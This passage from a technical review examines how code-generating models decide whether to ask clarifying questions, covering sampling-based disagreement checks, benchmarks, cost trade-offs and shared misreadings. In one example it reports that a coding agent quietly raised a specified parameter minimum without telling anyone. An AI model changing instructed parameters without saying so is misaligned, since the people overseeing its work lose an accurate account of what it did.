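For the shared-elements requirement, three programs would list each value once and three would keep duplicates. On ([1,1,2],[1,1,3]), the majority output would be [1] in the first group and [1,1] in the second, so CONTRA would keep the question. If one of the six programs crashed on an empty list, the other two in its group would still determine that group's majority output.

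This makes the comparison much less sensitive to isolated bugs. If each program has a 5% chance of a visible bug, ClarifyGPT's 25 samples would trigger a question 72% of the time, but two or more programs in a group of three would have such a bug only 0.7% of the time. A mistake that the model makes under both answers doesn't affect the comparison, because both groups give the same wrong output, but one that it makes consistently under only one answer can still cause a false result in CONTRA.

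Running the programs shows that the answer to a question about the requirement affects their behavior, but not whether the requirement already gives that answer. For example, programs that sort in ascending and descending order give different outputs even if the requirement specifies ascending order. CONTRA relies on the model's reading of the requirement to reject a question about sort order in this case.

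Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on ClarifyCodeBench with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, allowing up to five questions per task. Precision is the share of a method's questions that match a new gold question, and any question about one of the 80 complete tasks counts against precision. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. The table shows averages over the four models. In direct prompting, the model decides whether to ask. Ask-or-Assume adds a second agent that reviews this decision.

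| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyGPT | 16.59% | 28.29% | 20.37% |
| Direct prompting | 41.61% | 19.28% | 25.30% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.02% | 23.60% | 27.32% |
| CONTRA | 45.42% | 38.01% | 41.20% |

Disagreement among samples reveals gaps in the requirements that direct prompting misses, since ClarifyGPT's recall is nine points higher. But about five of every six ClarifyGPT questions match no new gold question. CONTRA does better on both measures, though it still misses more than 60% of the gold questions.

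To find out what each step contributes, Fang and colleagues removed them one at a time with GPT-5-mini:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CONTRA | 36.20% | 34.56% | 35.36% |
| Without running programs | 28.04% | 38.88% | 32.58% |
| Without the relevance check | 31.27% | 33.91% | 32.54% |
| Without the check for questions already answered | 26.46% | 32.40% | 29.13% |
| Without choosing questions by earlier replies | 20.96% | 36.72% | 26.69% |
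| ClarifyGPT, for comparison | 13.58% | 37.37% | 19.92% |

Running programs removes many unnecessary questions but also some necessary ones, so F1 improves by less than three points. Checking whether the requirement already answers a question helps more, though it only involves reading. Even without running any programs, CONTRA scores far above ClarifyGPT. Most of its advantage therefore comes from listing questions broadly and choosing among them carefully, with a smaller contribution from comparing outputs.

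Better questions made little difference to the final programs. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA's recall was 36.72%, compared with 15.12% for direct prompting, but pass@1 rose only from 62.50% to 64.63%. ClarifyGPT's pass@1 was 64.02%. A strong model may often guess the missing information correctly, and some gold questions may concern details that the tests don't check.

### How reliable are gold questions?

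All these scores depend on a model's judgment of whether two questions ask for the same thing. This judgment seems fairly reliable. Fang and colleagues compared it with human labels on a random subset and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. *ClarEval* (2026), another benchmark for clarifying questions, found that a rule-based matcher and a GPT-4o judge agreed on 96.5% of 200 turns. But both of those methods are automatic, so their agreement doesn't show that developers would find the questions useful.

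The list of gold questions is a bigger problem, because it covers only what the annotators deleted. A sensible question about any other open point counts as unnecessary, so true precision could be higher than the reported figures, especially for methods that ask many questions. The reply to such a question, that there is no ambiguity, may also mislead the model.

Some deletions may also have left the requirement with only one reading. In one example from ClarifyCodeBench, the task is to find a shortest palindrome that starts with a given string. The annotators deleted a sample that showed ABC becoming ABCBA, and the model's program returned ABCCBA. The remaining text still requires a shortest palindrome, so the program is wrong, although Fang and colleagues attribute the failure to the missing sample.

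Another example describes a stack of 100 cards. The annotators deleted a sentence saying that the stack is never empty when the program removes a card. The model's program then started with an empty stack and crashed. The requirement still said that there were 100 cards, so this too was a mistake the model should have avoided without asking the user.

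## Can the check be run on whole projects and by coding agents?

Nearly all the experiments so far compared single functions or database queries. Each program sampled for the shared-elements requirement takes two lists and returns one. Its result depends only on those two lists, and running it changes nothing else. Coding agents are language models that can edit files, run commands and react to the results. They now build and change whole projects, whose behavior is much harder to compare.

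Suppose a shop asks an agent for a small web service that shows which customers are on both of its mailing lists. The requirement leaves open whether a customer who signed up twice should appear twice, which is the same question about duplicates as before.

### What makes projects hard to compare

Separately written projects rarely share an interface. One sample of the mailing-list service might accept uploaded spreadsheets while another reads from a database, so no test input works for both.

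A project also has state, so the same request can give different results before and after an import. A test input therefore has to be a sequence of actions from a fixed starting point. Some effects, such as a deleted file or a sent email, never appear in a return value. A tool would have to record these effects and replace outside services with stand-ins, so that running 25 samples doesn't send real emails.

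Timing, network delays and random numbers can make the same version of a program behave differently from run to run. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, 2025) used a tool called PatchDiff to find differences in behavior between patches, which are sets of changes to a project's code. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), PatchDiff ran each version 20 times and recorded a difference only if one version passed every time and the other failed at least once. It found differences from the developers' own fixes in 260 of 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. Manual inspection of 77 of these found 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not determine whether the other 51 were correct.

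*Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (Inguglia, 2026) gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the same instructions for finding signals in simulated data. In the first run, they built 3,399 and 3,396 templates to match against the data, and both found all 100 signals. An exact comparison would flag the difference in template counts, which nobody needs to resolve. The instructions for the second run specified signal strengths between 7 and 50. Codex used that range, but Claude Code raised the minimum to 8, the threshold for detection, without saying so. Codex's pipeline then missed one signal, while Claude Code's missed none. This difference came from two readings of the instructions, but a tolerance loose enough to ignore a difference of three templates would also ignore a difference of one signal.

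A project can have many open points. Suppose it has ten, each with two possible readings, and each sample independently picks the first reading 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. Two samples agree on one point with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and on all ten with probability 0.68¹⁰, or about 2%. Nearly every sample would form its own behavioral cluster. Under ClarifyGPT's rule, the system would almost always ask for clarification, and the clusters wouldn't show which open points mattered.

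### Fixing the interface, isolating functions and comparing plans

One workaround is to fix the interface before sampling. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) could run 48 agent-written versions of one program on a million random inputs because all of them followed the same detailed specification. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends the looser check of giving a specification to two engineers or two models and comparing the command-line interfaces and output formats of their programs. This check also treats a difference in interface as a possible ambiguity, whereas fixing the interface means someone has already made that choice for the user.

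Samples of a game or website could be compared by what appears on the screen. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses benchmarks that grade projects from gameplay videos or by having an agent use the finished website, because unit tests with rigid interfaces can reject working software. But these graders judge one project at a time, and using them to compare samples would add their mistakes to the coding agent's.

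A second workaround is to sample only the part of the project that contains the open point. In the mailing-list service, the matching step is just the shared-elements function, so a tool could sample that function alone. But someone has to know which part to sample, and some open points, such as who may see the list, affect many parts.

Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, compared isolated pieces of a large project. Three model-based implementers converted 75 units of code from the Oracle database system to PostgreSQL, with and without an 18-document specification. The specification raised the share of code that loaded without errors from 72.0% to 97.3%, but agreement among the implementers rose only from 83.1% to 83.8%. They evidently made the same default choices without the specification, so their agreement was poor evidence that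 it had determined those choices. The test could have missed a modest effect, since the measured difference between the two conditions varied by a median of 14.4 percentage points across repeated runs on 25 of the units.

Disagreement could also mislead in a specification of this size. Implementers followed one rule 23% of the time when it appeared in a closing paragraph and 42% of the time when the same wording was in the main decision table. If only some samples follow a rule, the samples will disagree about a point that the specification settles.

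Comparing plans takes less work than building several projects, but plans vary in form as much as code does. In *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026), one agent wrote a specification of about 1,597 lines and another wrote one of about 193. A model could compare the plans by meaning, but a short plan may not mention the ambiguous point. If every plan for the mailing-list service says "find customers on both lists", the plans agree, and each agent decides how to handle duplicates later, when it writes the code.

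### The closest trial on whole repositories

Published tests of using disagreement among sampled programs to decide when to ask questions mostly cover single functions. The closest repository-scale experiment is *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which used repeated agent runs to build a benchmark. Pu and colleagues deleted information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, including software repairs and simulated office work. They ran an agent several times on each incomplete task and recorded which of the benchmark's checks each run passed. If every run failed, they labelled the missing information "outcome-critical". If at least one run succeeded, they labelled the task "divergent" when the runs passed different checks and "benign" when they all passed the same ones. A separate category covered deletions that created a different, valid task.

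Of 233 incomplete office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign, and 18 had become new tasks. The outcome-critical label doesn't show whether the runs failed in the same way, so we can't tell from these figures how often agents shared a misreading.

The method also needs checks with known answers, which a user with a new requirement doesn't have. And an agent's unreliability can look like ambiguity. For the software repairs, Pu and colleagues kept tasks that each reference model had solved at least once in three attempts. An agent that solves a task only one time in three would often look divergent even if the task description were complete.

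### How coding agents decide to ask

Current agents usually decide whether to ask by reading the requirement and the project. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents do this on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from Python repositories. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary that left out much of the detail. An agent worked from the full issue, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a simulated user who knew the full issue and which files needed changes.

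When the instructions required agents to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues as it did with the full text, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many. When asking was optional, most agents asked too little. Under a neutral instruction that allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries and asked unnecessarily about 8% of the full issues. An instruction that asking was critical to success lowered those rates to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder asked no questions under any of the three instructions.

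The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked about what they couldn't find there. They averaged about four questions per issue, compared with six for Qwen 3 Coder when it had to ask, and obtained nearly as much information. Agents on real projects can therefore find answers in the code to some of the questions that ClarifyGPT, which has only a short requirement to work from, would ask.

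These models date from 2024 and 2025. The test may also have made missing information easier to notice than usual. Real incomplete issues contain more code, error messages and links than GPT-4o's summaries did, so they look more like complete ones.

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, used one agent to look for missing information and another to write the code. On incomplete versions of SWE-bench Verified issues, the two agents solved 69.40%, compared with 61.20% for a single agent, and they asked more questions on complex issues than on simple ones. But when Fang and colleagues tested the method on competition problems, it asked fewer than a quarter of the gold questions.

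The agent can also rate its own uncertainty, which takes even less computation because it needs no extra samples. With a prompt by Matsnev, the agent scores the request before each action, from 0 if the goal specifies everything to 1 if critical details are missing, and must ask the user if the score reaches a set threshold. This method relies on the agent noticing that it has made an assumption.

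### SWE-Clar: from client request to working software

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 100 tasks based on freelance jobs from Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some project files, and questions a simulated client who knows the full requirements. A second model checks the client's replies. Once the agent stops asking questions, it gets no more help.

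Two runs then start from the same conversation. In one, the agent builds the software, and a task counts as passed only if every acceptance test passes. In the other, the agent answers three to seven questions about what the client wants, with half credit for partly correct answers. The runs are separate so that these questions don't give the builder hints. Li and colleagues fixed each task's interface in advance to make different projects testable, and the agent had to learn the interface from the files or the client.

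| Model | Tasks passed | Clarification score | Mean cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | $5.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | $9.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | $11.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | $1.97 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | $1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | $1.39 |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | $0.10 |

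Across the nine models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.89. Stronger models may simply be better at both jobs, so this alone doesn't show that understanding the client caused the better software. (GPT-6 Astra also helped to write the tasks and tests, which may have favored it.)

A comparison within the same models is more convincing. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks without asking questions, 49% after questioning the client, and 75% when it received the complete requirements at the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Questions helped, but the agents stopped asking too early. On average, they obtained full information about only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model.

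Asking during development worked worse than asking first. When the same two models could alternate between questions and coding, they passed only 26% and 13% of the tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the models confused abandoned assumptions with current requirements. This is evidence against waiting for a difference to show up in a half-built project, at least with these two cheaper models.

### When is the check worth its cost?

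The check pays when the expected saving from catching a wrong reading early exceeds the cost of sampling and interrupting the user:

p × d × L > S + q × I.

Here p is the chance that the agent would build the wrong reading, and d is the chance that the check catches the mistake in that case. L is the extra cost of discovering the mistake late. S is the cost of sampling and comparing, q is the chance that the check leads to a question, and I is the cost of that interruption.

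Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mailing-list agent has a 20% chance of handling duplicates wrongly, and that fixing this after delivery would cost $400. The check would catch the mistake 60% of the time, saving an average of 0.2 × 0.6 × $400 = $48. It would lead to a question half the time, and each question would cost $20 of the user's time, so the average cost of questions would be $10.

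If the check requires four extra versions of the whole service at $10 each, it costs $40 + $10 = $50, slightly more than it saves. If ten versions of the matching function are enough and cost $1 in total, the check costs $11 and is well worth it. The full check would also be worth running if the mistake cost $2,000, for example because the shop had mailed thousands of customers twice. The expected saving would then be $240. But a developer who already suspects that the requirements don't settle how to handle duplicates should just ask, because one question costs $20 and the samples cost $40.

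The invented figure of $10 is realistic for a long task. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), an agent run cost $10.80 and took 89 minutes on average. At that rate, ClarifyGPT's 25 samples would cost $270 and take 37 hours if run one after another.

The harm from late discovery is harder to estimate. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) told agents about their failures mid-project, and only 15.4% of the failed stages were fully correct within two further attempts. But late information isn't always harmful, since the 12 models finished 51.6% of the projects when the user introduced requirements in stages, compared with 40.3% when they received everything at once. In the staged projects, the user volunteered each new requirement, so the agent didn't have to realize that something was missing.

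Interruptions bother some users more than others. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its average score on the benchmark's checks rose by 25.6 points compared with runs without a user. When they told it that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points, so halving the interruptions reduced the benefit by about a third.

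The least certain number is d. The 60% in the example assumes that some samples handle duplicates as the user wants. If every sample is based on the same wrong reading, d is zero, and building more versions only adds to the cost.

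## How often do all samples agree on a wrong program?

Richter and Papadakis measured how often every sample makes the same wrong choice, which a check based on disagreement can't catch.

One of their examples is task 294 of MBPP, which asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types, such as integers, decimals and strings. For [3, 7.5, "a"], the largest number is 7.5 and the largest integer is 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number in every sample, but the benchmark's tests require the largest integer. The samples form a single behavioral cluster, so ClarifyGPT would not ask a clarifying question and the user would receive a program that fails.

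It is hard to blame the model for this. One of w3resource's *Python* exercises has almost the same wording as task 294, and its solution ranks every integer above every other value. The example list contains only integers and strings, so this ranking is probably meant to skip the strings. The solution crashes on ["a", 7.5, 3] because Python can't compare a string with a number. *MHPP* (2024), which audits older coding benchmarks, reports that MBPP's crowdworkers could use internet references and that nobody filtered out copied questions. If task 294 came from this exercise or a similar one, perhaps nobody deliberately chose to rank 3 above 7.5.

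### Benign and detrimental collapse

Richter and Papadakis call it semantic collapse when repeated sampling produces only one behavioral cluster. The collapse is benign if all the samples behave like P*, the program the user intends, and detrimental if they all behave like some other program P′.

In both cases the ten programs give identical outputs, so a tool can't distinguish the cases from the outputs alone. Doing so requires knowing the correct output for an input on which P* and P′ differ. In an experiment the hidden tests provide that output, but in practice only the user knows it.

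In the experiments, a task counts as detrimental collapse if all its samples fall into one cluster and none passes the hidden tests. Richter and Papadakis ran the samples on the inputs from those tests, so the programs in a cluster either all pass or all fail. The count includes both shared misreadings and shared coding errors.

### The models and the requirements

The study covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. Each wrote ten programs per task at temperature 0.8, except where the experiment varied those settings. The tasks were the 378 in MBPP+, the 164 in HumanEval+, and 182 LiveCodeBench problems published since January 2025. MBPP+ and HumanEval+ are versions of MBPP and HumanEval with many extra tests.

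Each benchmark also had deliberately ambiguous versions. For MBPP, these were the vague, incomplete and contradictory rewrites that Larbi and colleagues generated with GPT-4. Their reviewers judged that 93% of the rewrites contained the intended flaw and 85% sounded natural, and the researchers corrected the rest by hand.

The ambiguous HumanEval and LiveCodeBench tasks come from *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026). A model deleted one constraint from each description but left the worked examples in place. Readers can often infer the missing constraint from these examples. One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. The rewrite drops "distinct" and "positive", but an example still gives the answer 3 for n = 2 and k = 6. A careful reader can work out that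 repeats aren't allowed, because the answer is 1 + 2 and 1 + 1 would be smaller.

### How common is collapse?

Ambiguity makes samples disagree more. Claude Sonnet 4.5's incoherence was on average 2.79 times as high on the ambiguous versions as on the originals. But on 50% to 73% of the ambiguous MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, the ten samples still formed a single cluster, meaning they showed no disagreement.

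Many of these clusters were wrong:

| Benchmark | Detrimental collapse on original tasks | Rate on ambiguous versions, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 10% to 16% | 1.45 to 5.53 times |
| HumanEval | At least 3% | 1.07 to 3.67 times |
| LiveCodeBench | 18% to 32% | 0.92 to 1.00 times |

On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the rate of detrimental collapse ranged from 23% to 55%.

Combining the paper's figures for GPT-4.1-mini gives an approximate picture of what happens to every task:

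| Result of ten samples | MBPP, vague | HumanEval, ambiguous | LiveCodeBench, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree and are correct | 27.3% | 65.2% | 21.4% |
| All agree and are wrong | 23.0% | 11.0% | 31.9% |
| They disagree, and at least one is correct | 18.5% | 12.8% | 12.1% |
| They disagree, and none is correct | 31.2% | 11.0% | 34.6% |

When all ten samples agreed, they were wrong on 46% of the vague MBPP tasks, 14% of the HumanEval tasks and 60% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Agreement is therefore fairly good evidence that a program is correct on HumanEval, but very weak evidence on the other two.

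Methods like ClarifyGPT work best when the samples disagree and one of them does what the user wants, because the clarifying question can then be about how that program differs from the others. This happened on only 12% to 19% of tasks. On MBPP and LiveCodeBench, the samples more often disagreed and were all wrong.

Drawing more samples doesn't reliably produce a correct program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 44.0% of the vague MBPP tasks with one program. At least one of 25 programs was correct for 52.1% of them, so all 25 failed the tests on nearly half. With the original wording, it solved 79.7% of the tasks with one program and 85.2% with at least one of 25.

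### Sample count and price

Richter and Papadakis varied the number of samples with GPT-4.1-mini, apparently on the original tasks. The table shows the rate of detrimental collapse, along with the cost of sampling all 378 MBPP tasks:

| Samples per task | MBPP | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | MBPP cost, GPT-4.1-mini | MBPP cost, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.1% | 12.1% | 73.1% | $0.14 | $1.30 |
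| 5 | 19.6% | 6.7% | 52.2% | $0.72 | $6.52 |
| 10 | 11.1% | 3.0% | 32.4% | $1.44 | $13.04 |
| 25 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 26.4% | $3.59 | $32.60 |

A single sample always forms a single cluster, so the first row is just the share of tasks on which one program fails.

Going from 10 to 25 samples on MBPP with GPT-4.1-mini costs an extra $2.15 and eliminates about ten silent failures, at roughly 22 cents per failure. That seems cheap, although the extra samples only warn the user that something is wrong and don't provide a correct program. On HumanEval, they made no difference.

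Keeping the risk of an unseen behavior below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 samples, according to the sample-size formula. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for the MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they consider prohibitive at scale. That is about a dollar per function, so sampling this much could still be worthwhile for a few important functions.

The exact effect of the sample count is uncertain because some of the paper's figures don't fit together. If samples are independent and cluster i has probability p_i, then k samples all fall in one cluster with probability Σ p_i^k. If a share r of tasks has one cluster at ten samples, Jensen's inequality implies that the expected share at 25 samples is at least r^(24/9). Qwen3-32B had one cluster on 89.6% of the ambiguous HumanEval tasks at ten samples, so the share at 25 should be at least about 75%,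 but the paper reports 42.7%. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so something besides the number of samples probably differed between the two measurements.

### Temperature and test inputs

Raising the temperature reduces collapse without requiring more samples. As GPT-4.1-mini's temperature rose from 0.2 to 0.8, detrimental collapse fell from 15.1% to 11.1% on MBPP, from 6.1% to 3.0% on HumanEval and from 38.5% to 32.4% on LiveCodeBench. Raising it further to 1.0 reduced collapse by at most another 2.3 percentage points. As with incoherence, some of the extra disagreement may come from new coding errors.

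The main experiments use the inputs from the hidden tests, which a real tool wouldn't have. Richter and Papadakis therefore repeated the clustering for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 1,000 inputs that a model and type-aware mutation generated from the ambiguous requirement. Detrimental collapse became slightly more common on most of the ambiguous versions, by a factor of 1.03 on incomplete MBPP tasks and up to 1.14 on HumanEval. So the generated inputs missed a few differences between programs that the hidden tests' inputs revealed.

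On LiveCodeBench, detrimental collapse instead fell to 52% of its previous rate. Richter and Papadakis suggest that the generated inputs better match the model's understanding of the task. Alternatively, mutation may have produced inputs that violate the problem's constraints, which can split a cluster without revealing a real difference between its programs.

### Does asking questions help?

Richter and Papadakis also simulated clarification dialogues with GPT-4.1-mini. When its samples formed more than one cluster, it asked a question, and a language model that knew the intended behavior answered as the user. GPT-4.1-mini then added the answer to the requirement and sampled again, which ClarifyGPT doesn't do. The dialogue ended when all the samples fell into one cluster, and the user received a program from that cluster.

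| Tasks | Correct without dialogue | Correct after dialogue | Agreed and wrong, no question asked | Agreed and wrong after one question | Agreed and wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, vague | 36.4% | 51.3% | 23.0% | 37.3% | 48.7% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 32.3% | 42.1% | 48.7% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 49.7% | 76.5% | 86.2% |
| HumanEval, ambiguous | 71.4% | 82.9% | 11.0% | 13.4% | 17.1% |
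| LiveCodeBench, ambiguous | 25.2% | 26.4% | 31.9% | 48.4% | 73.6% |

The final results for vague and incomplete tasks are identical. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B also have identical or nearly identical pass rates on incomplete and contradictory tasks. These may be copying errors, so the other three rows are a safer basis for conclusions.

On the vague MBPP tasks, the dialogues raised the pass rate by 14.9 points, but it was still 24.5 points below the model's score on the original wording. For 23.0% of tasks, the user received a wrong program without being asked anything. By the end, all the samples agreed on a wrong program for 48.7% of tasks.

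In every row, the final pass rate and the final rate of detrimental collapse add up to 100%. This is because the stopping rule lets a dialogue end only when all samples fall in one cluster, and the programs in a cluster either all pass or all fail. Disagreement among the samples therefore can't reveal any of the remaining failures. A wrong program probably looks more trustworthy when the user has answered several questions and all ten samples agree on it.

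Single programs were wrong less often after a dialogue (48.7%) than without one (63.6%), so the rise from 23.0% to 48.7% doesn't mean that the questions made the programs worse. The dialogues fixed some failures. In others, samples that had disagreed before the dialogue agreed on a wrong program after it.

About half of the vague MBPP tasks triggered at least one question. On those tasks, the figures imply that a single program was correct roughly 18% of the time before the dialogue and 48% afterwards. The estimated rate rose from 26% to 74% on HumanEval, but only from 8% to 11% on LiveCodeBench.

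Richter and Papadakis point out that questions often fail because they only address points on which the samples differ. Suppose ten programs for the mixed-list task all return the largest number but differ in what they return for a list with no numbers. The model asks about that case, the user answers, and the next ten programs agree. They all still return 7.5 for [3, 7.5, "a"], although the model never asked how to treat decimals.

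A real user might do worse than a simulated user who knows the intended behavior, but might also mention without being asked that only integers count.

### Misreadings and shared coding errors

The rate of detrimental collapse is an upper limit on the rate of shared misreadings, which are probably much rarer than that on LiveCodeBench. Deleting a constraint from LiveCodeBench descriptions left the collapse rate unchanged or slightly lower, so missing information can't explain much of it. Akli and colleagues found the same pattern in correctness. Across all their edits to LiveCodeBench descriptions, almost as many programs went from failing to passing as from passing to failing. On HumanEval, only 40 programs improved for every 100 that got worse.

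One of their examples shows how a program can be wrong even when the requirements are unambiguous. The task is to find the shortest route that visits every city in a road network. The correct formula doubles the total length of the roads and subtracts the longest path. A model subtracted the longest single road instead and answered 14 rather than 11. If ten samples all used that formula, they would count as detrimental collapse, but the user would have nothing to clarify. The LiveCodeBench dialogues fit this explanation, since even a user who knew the intended behavior could hardly help.

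On original MBPP tasks, some of the programs that all samples agree on may be marked wrong only because the tests are faulty. EvalPlus, the project behind MBPP+, removed some tasks whose original tests were wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) excluded another 28 of the remaining 378 because every program that passed the basic tests failed the extended ones. The main cause was a bug in how the test code compared large numbers. GPT-4.1-mini's rate of 11.1% corresponds to about 42 tasks. The bug could account for many of these tasks if it was also in the test code Richter and Papadakis used, but EvalPlus may have fixed it by then.

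The increase from the original to the ambiguous versions is therefore more informative than the total, because faulty tests and most coding errors affect both versions and largely cancel out. For GPT-4.1-mini, detrimental collapse rose by about 12 percentage points on vague MBPP tasks and 8 on HumanEval. These are reasonable rough estimates of how often the changed wording led every sample to the same wrong program.

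### How realistic are the ambiguous requirements?

Even this increase may include cases that aren't misreadings. One MBPP task was originally to check whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit, but the incomplete version only says to "check if two numbers differ". Any sensible programmer would write a simple comparison, which would fail the tests. The one-bit check is no longer a plausible reading of the requirement, so the incomplete version describes a different task rather than an ambiguous one.

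Contradictory rewrites have a similar problem. One version of the shared-elements requirement asks for the similar elements of two lists, "but only include elements not in both". If ten programs all returned the elements found in only one list, they would agree and follow an explicit instruction, but fail the original tests.

Other rewrites barely change the task. One changed "the first duplicate element in a given array of integers" to "the first duplicate in an array". When all the sampled programs agree on that requirement, they are usually correct, which lowers the measured rate of detrimental collapse.

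Some benchmark tasks are ambiguous even before anyone modifies them. Richter and Papadakis list 12 original MBPP tasks that they found ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, including the mixed-list task. In the *MHPP* audit of model errors on MBPP, 10.59% of the errors came from unclear descriptions and 8.23% from missing constraints or incorrect tests.

*TestJack* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for coding agents, found underspecified prompts even in tasks that their creators had written from scratch and reviewed. In one, the prompt describes a behavior "while auto_scroll is enabled" but doesn't specify what should happen when automatic scrolling is off. Every model that had passed the task ignored that case. The official tests didn't reveal this because they checked the initial state only with automatic scrolling on, where both readings of the prompt give the same result.

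Mitsui avoided benchmarks with hidden tests because they settle such gaps in advance. Of Mitsui's own tasks, 36 had two acceptable readings, one of which was assigned. Without guidance, most of Claude Sonnet 5's five samples followed the other reading on 10 of these tasks, and most of GPT-5.5's did so on 11. That is almost a third of the tasks, even though both models are newer than the three that Richter and Papadakis tested. In some of those cases, a minority of samples may have followed the assigned reading and revealed the ambiguity.

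## Why do samples share a misreading, and do different models help?

Sampling a model many times shows which programs it tends to write for a requirement, and these may cover only a small part of what the requirement could mean. A reading can be natural to the user even though the model almost never writes a program that follows it. In the temperature example with a score gap of 6, about 1,250 samples at temperature 0.8 would give an even chance of seeing a program that keeps duplicates.

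### Why one reading can dominate

The experiments on semantic collapse measured how often samples agree on a wrong program but didn't test for causes inside the models, so explanations for this agreement are partly conjecture.

The most obvious explanation for a shared misreading is convention, since samples reflect how common each reading was in the training data. But convention alone shouldn't eliminate the rarer reading. If 5% of the relevant programs kept duplicates and the model reproduced that share, there would be a 72% chance that at least one of 25 samples kept them.

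Models also seem to write less varied code than they were trained on, according to work by Wu and colleagues described in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The code varied even less in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training that rewards the answers people prefer. Changing the temperature or the prompt didn't fix this. If the reduced variety cut the share of programs that keep duplicates from 5% to 0.5%, 25 samples would include one only 12% of the time. This effect is conjecture, since less varied code could still cover the same readings.

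Test inputs written by the same model can fail to reveal differences between the samples' readings, though they can't cause the samples to share a reading. This effect is probably small, since generated inputs missed only a few differences when Richter and Papadakis tried them on MBPP and HumanEval.

### The theory of coincident failure

Engineers worried about shared mistakes long before language models wrote programs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Some systems react to disagreement instead. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes how Swedish State Railways ran two signal-control programs and turned the lights red if their results differed. Like ClarifyGPT, this check catches a mistake only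 if the programs don't share it.

If ten versions of a program each failed independently on 10% of cases, all ten would fail together on one case in ten billion (0.1¹⁰). Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why this estimate can be far too optimistic. Some cases are harder than others, so even programs written by people who never communicate tend to fail on the same ones.

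Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular case. Two versions written separately both fail on that case with probability θ². Averaging over all cases gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term, (E[θ])², would be the probability of a joint failure if failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard, and otherwise it makes joint failures more likely than that.

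For sampled programs, a case is a requirement and a version is a sample. The table shows three ways in which a model could be wrong 10% of the time over 100 requirements:

| Chance that a sample is wrong | Two samples both wrong | Ten samples all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on every requirement | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% on 20 requirements, 0% on 80 | 5% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 100% on 10 requirements, 0% on 90 | 10% | 1 in 10 |

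In the last row, the model always misreads the same ten requirements, so drawing more samples makes no difference. The variance is 0.09, nine times the 0.01 that independence predicts for two samples.

Real results are closer to the last row than to the first. A single program from GPT-4.1-mini failed on 24.1% of the original MBPP tasks. If failures were independent, ten programs would all fail on about one task in 1.5 million, but all ten agreed on a wrong program for 11.1% of tasks.

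Ten programs can all be wrong but give different outputs, in which case a method like ClarifyGPT would still ask a question. The chance that all samples fail is therefore an upper limit on the chance of a silent failure, in which the wrong programs agree and the method asks nothing.

### Tests with people and coding agents

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they trusted.

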